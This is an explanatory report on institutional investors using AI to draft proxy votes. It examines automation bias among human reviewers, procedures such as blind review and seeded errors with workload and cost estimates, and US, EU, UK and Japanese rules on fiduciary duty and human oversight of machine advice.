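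Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a problem with letting the software select which items are difficult for it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, they asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time with no AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions.

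A second group used a system that hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". This partly restored their accuracy. But they were more likely than clinicians without AI to leave a patient's condition untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their own practice. Hidden predictions changed the clinicians' decisions even though they had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction gave no information about the patient.

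A voting reviewer who learns that the software declined to draft a recommendation might likewise take this as a hint about how to vote. Investors should therefore use mainly fixed rules to decide which items go to a reviewer, and should not tell the reviewer why an item was sent. They also need people to decide a random sample of the items classified as routine, because rules written in advance would have missed the awkward fact in the Abbott proposal.

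### Regular drafting without AI

An investor can have analysts draft recommendations on some items directly from the filing, without machine help. Analysts then keep practising the skill, recruits learn it, and the investor collects recommendations that no earlier draft has influenced. The investor can also use these recommendations to test new software.

The medical evidence doesn't establish whether people need practice, or how much. Polish endoscopists' unassisted work got worse after AI was introduced, but Norwegian doctors showed no significant lasting loss. The case for protecting practice is stronger for new analysts. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted it after a superficial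 check.

Managers will be inclined to cancel manual drafting at the busiest time of year, or to reserve it for easy items. Preventing cancellations requires a minimum number of manual drafts for the season, with most of them completed before the peak. Selecting items at random from the contested ones would prevent managers from choosing only easy items.

### Ballots that stay blank until someone decides

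An investor can also set its platform to leave contested items blank until a person has chosen a vote. In the 20 May example, a fund that ignored its ballot would cast no vote on executive pay instead of 400,000 votes against the plan. The platform could still submit the votes on directors and the auditor automatically.

The rule makes more work for staff if it applies to whole ballots rather than single items. If 45% of meetings include a contested item, roughly the share at which Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item, an investor with 3,000 meetings of ten items each would have about 1,350 ballots with a contested item. If it left those ballots entirely blank, its staff would have to fill in about 13,500 items, most of them routine.

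Leaving an item blank can also affect the result. When a merger needs the support of a majority of all outstanding shares, an uncast vote has the same effect as a vote against. A reviewer who faces 40 blanks on the last afternoon may also copy the draft into each one. We cannot tell from Hu and colleagues' data how often reviewers would do this, because the funds that switched off automatic submission chose to do so and may have been unusually attentive.

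### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airport screening is the best working precedent for testing reviewers routinely. Airports add fake threats to the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags and tell the screener immediately whether a suspected threat was a fake. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold. The idea is older than these systems, and Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

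In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 airport screeners over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of those. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had almost 50% higher odds of detecting the real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so their scores overstated how well they would detect a real threat.

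Judging individual screeners takes a lot of data. A rough comparison between them required about 100 fakes each while the test was still hard enough. A score reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining required 214 on average. The number needed for such a score roughly doubled over the four years, because screeners came to catch more than 90% of the fakes and the test no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

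Becker and colleagues measured how much planted targets can improve detection. They asked students to search for letters that rarely appeared, and added trials in which one of these letters was always present. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggests the added trials helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

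In another experiment, students looked for two letters, but some students saw only one of them in the extra trials. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, a voting firm that seeds only wrong salaries may train its reviewers to look for wrong salaries without making them better at noticing a missing explanation. Reading a proxy statement is very different from scanning a screen for a letter, but the firm would be prudent to seed every kind of error it wants reviewers to catch.

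### One voting season

These procedures can be combined for the investor from the earlier workload example, which votes on 30,000 items at 3,000 meetings over ten weeks. Suppose 1,500 items are contested. The times below are invented, but they show where the effort would go:

| Items | Number | What people do | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers, contested elections, items no rule covers, contested votes at the largest holdings | 300 | One person votes blind and another argues the other side | 105 | 525 |
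| Other contested items | 1,200 | One person votes blind, then reads the draft and gives reasons | 40 | 800 |
| Routine items | 28,500 | Software votes, and people decide a random 600 blind | 15 | 150 |
| Seeded errors | 60 | Staff prepare and withdraw the false draft, and a second person reviews the correct one | 100 | 100 |
| Drafting without AI | 100 of the 1,200 | An analyst writes the whole recommendation | 50 extra | 83 |

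The total is 1,658 hours. Each reviewer works 300 hours in the season, so the investor needs six reviewers. That is an average over the season, and if half the meetings fall within two weeks, the contested items alone would occupy about 11 people in that period. Blind review helps a little, because analysts can start as soon as a company files its proxy statement, without waiting for a draft. The investor would still have to borrow analysts from its research teams or hire temporary staff.

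All 1,500 contested items stay blank on the platform until someone decides. A week before each cut-off, the system sends a list of undecided items to the head of stewardship, the executive in charge of voting.

Reviewers also need breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The EU limits their sessions to 20 minutes, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over time. A 20-minute limit is too short for reading a merger agreement, but the investor could still cap how long anyone approves drafts without a break.

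Before the season starts, the investor writes down what will cause it to stop using automated drafts, and who can give the order:

- **One doubtful draft.** Any reviewer can discard it and write a new one, without asking permission.
- **A repeated error in the routine sample.** If the software has miscounted independent directors at several Japanese companies, the quality lead stops automated votes on Japanese directors that day. Staff then recheck votes the investor can still change.
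- **More than 2% of sampled routine votes wrong.** People approve every routine item in the affected markets until the cause is clear.
- **At least 16 of the first 30 seeded errors missed.** Analysts return to manual drafting on contested items for two weeks.
- **A new model or supplier.** Analysts draft contested items by hand until the new system has passed a test on past meetings.

The rule about seeded errors separates good teams from bad ones fairly well. If errors are independent, a team with a true miss rate of 30% would trigger it less than 1% of the time, and a team with a true miss rate of 70% would trigger it about 98% of the time. It would be unfair to use the same results against individuals, because six people sharing 60 seeded errors see only about ten each a season. At that rate, each would need more than 20 seasons to reach the airport's average of 214.

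The quality lead keeps the answer key for the seeded errors and reports to the head of stewardship, not to the team that runs the software. Either of them can suspend automated drafting without the other's agreement. To restart it, both of them and a risk officer must agree, after reviewers have passed a test with new seeded errors. The manager who bought the system should have no say in either decision.

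The investor can suspend AI drafts only if its staff have time to replace them. Two weeks of manual drafting on the 1,200 ordinary contested items would add about 125 hours of work outside the peak but 500 hours in the busiest fortnight. The investor should therefore plant the first 30 errors before the peak. It should also decide in advance which votes it would leave uncast, or base on a proxy adviser's report, if it had to suspend AI drafts during the peak.

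### Whether any savings remain

A manager might object that all this review takes away the reason for buying the software. The answer depends on what the investor would otherwise do. Suppose that drafting by hand takes five minutes for a routine item and 90 for a contested one, and that quick approval of a draft takes one minute for either:

| Hours per season | All by hand | The procedure above | Quick approval |
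|---|---|---|---|
| 28,500 routine items | 2,375 | 150 | 475 |
| 1,500 contested items | 2,250 | 1,508 | 25 |
| Total | 4,625 | 1,658 | 500 |

The procedure takes about a third of the time of manual drafting, and three-quarters of the saving comes from routine items. Routine items also take less time than they do under quick approval, because deciding 600 items properly is quicker than clicking through 28,500. If blind votes on the 1,200 ordinary contested items took twice as long, the total would rise to 2,458 hours, a little over half the time manual drafting takes.

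But the procedure takes 1,158 more hours than quick approval, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the size of the holdings. Suppose an analyst costs $100 an hour, the right vote would raise a company's value by 1%, the investor has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, and careful review has a 10% chance of correcting a wrong vote. A 40-minute review costs $67, so it pays for itself only if the investor owns at least $67 million of the company's shares. For a merger where 10% of the value is at stake, the longer review costs $175 and pays for itself at holdings of $17.5 million.

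The objection is therefore right about small holdings, where a custom policy or an agreement with clients not to vote would often make more sense. It is much weaker for a large manager with hundreds of millions of dollars in a company's shares.

Quick approval may also save less time than it appears to. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that workers who used AI for parts of a task were 24.3% faster than those without it, while workers who handed over the whole task and checked the result were 17.7% slower. The second figure may rest on few people, because only a quarter of the AI users worked that way. But it suggests that a firm can't assume a finished draft will save time if someone has to check it properly.

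Ma and colleagues found that the ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce how much of the task they completed. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who thinks that professionals may accept extra steps when the stakes are high but that people usually abandon demanding systems in routine work. If an investor required blind votes on uncontested auditors, its reviewers would probably soon type "For" without reading anything, and the habit could spread to more important votes.

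## What the law requires of people who rely on machine advice

An investment adviser whose staff approve every draft without reading it may be within the law, at least in the United States. The SEC holds the adviser responsible for each vote, whoever or whatever drafted it, but does not require a person to look at each one. It is mostly concerned with whether the process behind the vote was reasonable. European lawmakers have written more about human review of AI, but mainly for decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs.

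### Fiduciary duty in voting

Investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act in their clients' interest. They owe each client a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. When an adviser votes for a client, the duty of care requires it to understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires it to disclose conflicts of interest and not put the firm's interests first. One example of a conflict is a manager who runs a company's pension plan and may be reluctant to oppose that company's executive pay.

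The duty covers only what the adviser has agreed to do. A client can keep the right to vote or hand over only part of it, but can't waive the duty for whatever the adviser takes on. If the contract gives the adviser general control of the portfolio and doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the right to vote as included.

### The 2003 rule and votes without discretion

Under the SEC's *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003), a registered investment adviser commits a form of fraud if it votes clients' shares without written policies reasonably designed to serve the clients' interests. It must also describe those policies to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted. The SEC refused to publish a list of approved procedures because the firms it regulated were too varied.

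Its main concern was conflicts of interest, and the solutions it offered favoured votes that involved little judgement. An adviser with a conflict could show that it had applied a policy fixed in advance that left little discretion, or that it had followed an independent third party's recommendation under such a policy. An adviser that used its own judgement on a conflicted vote therefore had more to justify than one that followed ISS's recommendation.

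Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in his January 2026 speech that the agency helped to create the reliance it now criticises. He said that SEC staff letters, since withdrawn, had more or less shown advisers how to avoid their own conflicts by outsourcing votes. Many then outsourced ordinary votes too, where they had no conflict. The SEC had already warned in its 2019 guidance that outside advice may reduce a conflict but does not relieve the adviser of its duty to vote in the client's interest.

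AI makes this old defence more tempting, because a manager with a conflict could claim that software with no pension business to protect decided the vote. But a manager with an in-house system chooses the model and writes its instructions. Lee and Souther's results changed when they gave their model a different role, so a manager could get the votes it wanted by adjusting the instructions, without changing individual ballots.

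The 2003 rule also requires an adviser to keep any document it prepared that was material to a voting decision or that recorded the basis for it. If software writes the reasons and a reviewer approves them unchanged, the draft may be the only such document. A firm that overwrites its drafts could then have no record of its reasons to show an SEC examiner.

### What counts as a reasonable investigation

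The most important standard for machine-drafted votes comes from the 2019 guidance. An adviser should investigate enough to make sure its vote is not based on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". The investigation has to be reasonably designed, so a single wrong vote does not prove a breach.

In the 20 May example, the company filed its reply about the second share award on 12 May, and the platform submitted the fund's ballot four days later. If the fund's software checks for new filings every day and missed this one because of a fault, the fund could argue that its process was sound. If nobody designed the system to look for replies, the fund has a much weaker case, because the SEC has suggested considering new information.

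"Reasonable" can't mean fully researching every proposal, because the average fund voted on 1,504 of them at US-listed companies in the 2017 season, according to fund industry figures cited in the guidance. The SEC asked advisers to consider which matters, such as mergers and contested elections, need company-specific analysis, and how much the vote could affect the value of the client's investment. It also asked advisers with several clients to consider whether one policy suits them all, since investors in a growth fund and an income fund may want different things from the same company.

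The guidance also says that an investment adviser choosing a proxy adviser should consider whether that firm has the capacity and competence to analyse the issues, including adequate staff and technology, and whether it has disclosed enough about its methods for a client to understand the factors behind a recommendation. A vendor of AI-drafted advice can disclose its model and instructions, but it may not be able to explain how the model weighed the factors in a case-by-case vote, because the reasons the model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer.

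The SEC's guidance on evaluating outside help applies to any third party that assists substantively with voting, so it would probably cover a company that sells voting software. It applies less well to an in-house system, because there is no third party to evaluate. When JPMorgan and Wells Fargo replaced proxy advisers with their own systems, they still had a general duty to investigate, but much of the SEC's detailed advice on how to meet it no longer applied. That advice would still make a good checklist for a firm's own software.

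The SEC asked advisers to review errors in a proxy adviser's work that they become aware of and find credible. This standard leaves a gap when reviewers are inattentive, because those who never open the filing become aware of very few errors. The SEC could still argue that a process in which nobody ever finds an error is not reasonably designed, but it would need evidence of errors that a reasonable process would have caught.

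### The executive order on proxy advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (White House, 2025). It names ISS and Glass Lewis but doesn't itself change what an investment adviser must do when it votes. Huber, Rosemergy and colleagues (2025) explain in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors* that the order directs agencies including the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Labor to act.

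According to Daly, the order asks the SEC's chairman to consider whether to make proxy advisers register as investment advisers and whether to make them disclose more about their methods and conflicts. The chairman must also examine whether an investment adviser breaches its duty by following a proxy adviser's recommendations on non-financial factors, including environmental and social ones.

The order also raises the question of whether investors who follow the same proxy adviser form a "group". Investors who agree to act together and jointly own more than 5% of a company's shares have to report their holdings as if they were one owner. Twelve managers with 0.5% each would pass that threshold. Daly said there is a real concern that habitually following a proxy adviser could draw an investment adviser into such a group. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment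 Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* predicts that the industry will challenge any SEC rule along those lines.

Like most ISS clients, managers whose votes match because they use the same AI model have made no agreement with one another. If the SEC based such a rule on matching votes, it would have trouble explaining why those managers should be exempt.

According to Mayer Brown, the Department of Labor issued guidance in April 2026 on how the fiduciary duties in federal pension law apply to proxy voting. Bloomberg reports that the SEC sued ISS in 2026, and that in November a court ordered ISS to hand over voting data and client identities for each vote. The SEC may then be able to see which clients almost always follow ISS's advice, something outsiders can only estimate from public filings.

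### Daly's doubts and his conditions for using AI

When Daly asked about near-identical voting records in January, he was partly asking whether clients were benefiting from their investment adviser's own expertise. He also asked whether an adviser that routinely follows recommendations without a tailored arrangement or its own analysis has made a reasonable inquiry into its client's objectives. He answered "Maybe" and said the matter was worth thinking about. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a proxy adviser under specific instructions and with periodic review.

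Daly was speaking for himself as director of the division, not for the SEC or its commissioners. His doubts suggest what SEC staff may look into, but an adviser does not break a rule merely by having a voting record that Daly would question.

He was enthusiastic about AI. He imagined an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with an adviser's stated values and produce recommendations almost for free. He said that AI, done right, "enhances—not replaces—human judgment", but that advisers need to train these agents, review their output, and consider transparency, auditability and fiduciary duty when they use AI.

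The cost of AI-assisted voting depends mainly on what reviewing the output involves, which Daly did not explain. His remark about how hard it is to override a default was aimed at proxy advisers, but an AI agent's recommendation on a pre-filled ballot is also a default, so an investor who replaced ISS with an agent could have the same problem.

His two main suggestions are also in tension. He argued that many systematic managers should feel free not to vote, because voting costs money and brings their clients no measurable benefit. If AI makes recommendations nearly free, this argument weakens. It is stronger if the cost includes proper review, but then AI voting is no longer nearly free.

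### The SEC's 2026 release

Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports that Daly later repeated his call for managers to reassess their practices and said that SEC staff were working on policy. The result was the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued on 2 December 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026), the SEC thereby formally adopted the view that an adviser may choose not to vote.

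The SEC's stated purpose for the release is to clarify how the 2019 guidance applies to newer voting arrangements, especially for passive strategies, which it defines broadly to include quantitative and systematic strategies as well as index funds. The SEC did not take up Daly's suggestions about AI in its announcement, and K&L Gates does not mention AI in its summary. An adviser that keeps the right to vote and uses AI to exercise it still has to meet the 2019 standard of a reasonable investigation.

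The arrangements have very different effects on discretion. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, explains the last three in the table:

| Arrangement | What happens to the shares | Who exercises discretion |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | They are not voted or counted towards a quorum | Nobody |
| Abstain on everything | They count towards a quorum but support neither side | Nobody |
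| Mirror voting | The adviser splits them in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes | The other shareholders |
| Pass-through voting | The adviser splits them according to the preferences of the fund's investors | The fund's investors, or whoever wrote the policies they choose from |
| Hybrid | The adviser votes only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested elections | The adviser, on those matters |

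A quorum is the minimum number of shares that must be represented for a meeting to be valid. The SEC cites a September 2026 working paper by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, who estimate that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part.

An agreement to abstain avoids the problem of careless review, since nobody has a draft to review. It is also honest, because the client knows that nobody is exercising judgement. The adviser must disclose the arrangement fully and get the client's informed consent. For a fund, the board gives that consent, and the National Law Review advises boards to take care in doing so.

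Mirror voting leaves the percentages unchanged when a vote depends on the majority of votes cast, but it can decide a merger that needs a majority of all outstanding shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and index funds whose staff have formed no view on the merger hold 20 million of them. Other investors vote 60 million shares, 42 million of them for the merger. If the index funds abstain, the merger has the support of 42% of all shares and fails. If they mirror the 70% support among other voters, they add 14 million votes, and the merger passes with 56%.

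Mirror voting also doesn't remove machine advice from the result. In this example, 60 million votes determine how 80 million are cast, so the influence of each voter who isn't mirroring grows by a third. If many of those voters submitted pre-filled ballots without opening them, the mirroring funds add weight to those pre-filled choices.

Pass-through voting gives the choice to the people whose money is at stake. Almazora reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier. Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participating investors by the end of July, with $151.3 billion in assets. Weighted by assets, 38% of their selections were to follow the company's board, 28% to follow the fund's own policy and 1% to use mirror voting. Most of these investors are choosing a policy rather than voting on individual proposals. Those who chose the fund's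 own policy have returned the decision to the manager, who may use AI to carry it out.

The hybrid arrangement fits the evidence on review best. A manager that votes only on mergers and contested elections can give each one careful attention. But the arrangement would leave out executive pay, which involves some of the hardest case-by-case judgements, unless the client and the adviser agreed to add it.

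The day after the release, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told an audience in New York that advisers remain responsible for voting decisions when they use proxy advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He urged them to rely less on any single source of voting advice, which would be sensible advice about language models too.

### Disclosure in the EU, Britain and Japan

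The EU relies more on disclosure. Under the Shareholder Rights Directive, as amended in 2017, proxy advisers must publish each year how they prepare their advice, including the essential features of their methods and models, their main sources of information, and the procedures and staff qualifications that support the quality of their recommendations. They must also report how they apply a code of conduct, or explain why they don't have one, and tell clients about conflicts of interest.

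A proxy adviser that uses a language model to weigh factors would have trouble describing the essential features of its methods without mentioning the model. But the directive does not require proxy advisers to publish how many drafts their analysts change or how many errors the analysts miss.

Institutional investors and asset managers have a separate duty to publish an engagement policy, describe their voting each year, explain their most significant votes and report their use of proxy advisers, or to explain why they have chosen not to. An investor that replaces its proxy adviser with in-house software may therefore have less to report about the source of its advice. Readers told that it no longer uses a proxy adviser could easily conclude that its own staff now do the analysis.

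Britain kept similar disclosure duties for proxy advisers after leaving the EU. It also has a voluntary Stewardship Code, which sets out how investors should look after their clients' money. The current version took effect in January 2026 and includes principles specifically for proxy advisers. Signatories report on what they do, so the code's effect depends on whether clients read the reports and ask for evidence.

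Japan's Stewardship Code, last revised in June 2025, deals with robo-voting most directly. Investors who sign it should vote on their own responsibility and judgement, and not depend mechanically on a proxy adviser's recommendations. Proxy advisers should have enough staff and resources to base their advice on accurate information about each company. The code is voluntary, and signatories either comply or explain why they don't. It doesn't specify how to tell mechanical dependence from agreement, which is just as difficult in the United States.

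### The EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on human review is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

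These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main uses that count as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Shareholder voting is not on the list. One entry covers AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, but it is listed under democratic processes and concerns political votes.

The entry on employment comes closer to including voting software. It covers systems intended to make decisions about the terms of a working relationship or to evaluate people's performance in one, and shareholders vote on executives' pay and directors' seats. A lawyer could argue that the entry applies, but the argument seems weak, since an investor with 0.5% of the shares does not employ the chief executive, and many pay votes are only advisory. On a natural reading of the Act, an investor does not have to follow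 Article 14, though it could choose to.

The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The original deadline for Annex III uses was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in 2026 through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. Some industry papers still give the old date.

Article 14 also requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Training did not stop planted errors from misleading physicians in the Pakistan trial. Article 14 would do more for accuracy if regulators read "effectively" as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors.

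### When approval counts as a decision

Data protection law offers two tests of whether a person who approved a machine's output actually made the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on every result.

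The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to applicants, and the bank would be unable to.

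Britain's test is more specific about what the reviewer does. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the law has treated a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers' involvement should be active, not a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should weigh it up and consider all the available data and other relevant factors.

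The tests can give different results. Suppose one analyst approves 60 drafts in an hour without opening a filing, while another reads every filing, forms a view and also approves all 60. Only the second passes the British test. A court that looked only at how often each analyst followed the draft, as it might based on the figures in the SCHUFA case, could not tell them apart. But the British test requires evidence of what reviewers did, which a firm can stage more easily than it can change a pattern of results.

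Neither test governs share votes, because both protect individuals against automated decisions that use their personal data. A company whose pay plan fails is not an individual. A director who loses a seat is an individual, but the shareholders decide that together, and a single investor's software probably doesn't come close to deciding it. The tests are still useful to a fund board, which could ask a manager how often contested votes depart from the draft, following the SCHUFA case, and what reviewers read before they agreed, as the British regulator would.

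### Can requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. The requirement then gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so a government can justify a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of the people who chose the system.

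Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first part of this argument. The Cigna case, if the allegations are true, is an example of the second, because doctors' signatures suggested a review that never took place. A provider of voting advice may likewise find it easier to sell a weak drafting system if it advertises its recommendations as "human-reviewed" than if it admits that nobody checks them.

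One reply is that people do some kinds of oversight better than others. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers caught most of the simple mistakes, but not the broken definitions. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, making participants think first helped them when the AI was wrong. These results are a reason not to rely on an untested reviewer, but they don't show that every review must fail.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue instead in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person in an automated decision. The person may also be needed to explain the decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people affected with respect. Lawmakers should therefore specify which job they want the person to do. A company may reasonably want someone at the fund who can explain a vote against its board, even if that person does not make the vote more accurate.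 But the fund should not then describe that person as a safeguard against errors.

A supporter of mandatory review could also say that without it, governments would use the same flawed systems with nobody watching. Green answers that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. This is a good answer for governments willing to wait for such evidence, though it could delay systems that are better than the officials they would assist.

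His proposal needs changes to apply to shareholder voting. People can't opt out of a government's decisions, but a pension fund can dismiss its manager, and nobody would hold a public consultation on a fund's voting software. The closest equivalent to consultation is the client's informed consent. The SEC expects it when an adviser and its client agree to limit voting, but has set no similar condition for an adviser that keeps its voting authority and starts using AI drafts. A fund board could set one itself by refusing to approve the software until the manager shows how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch.
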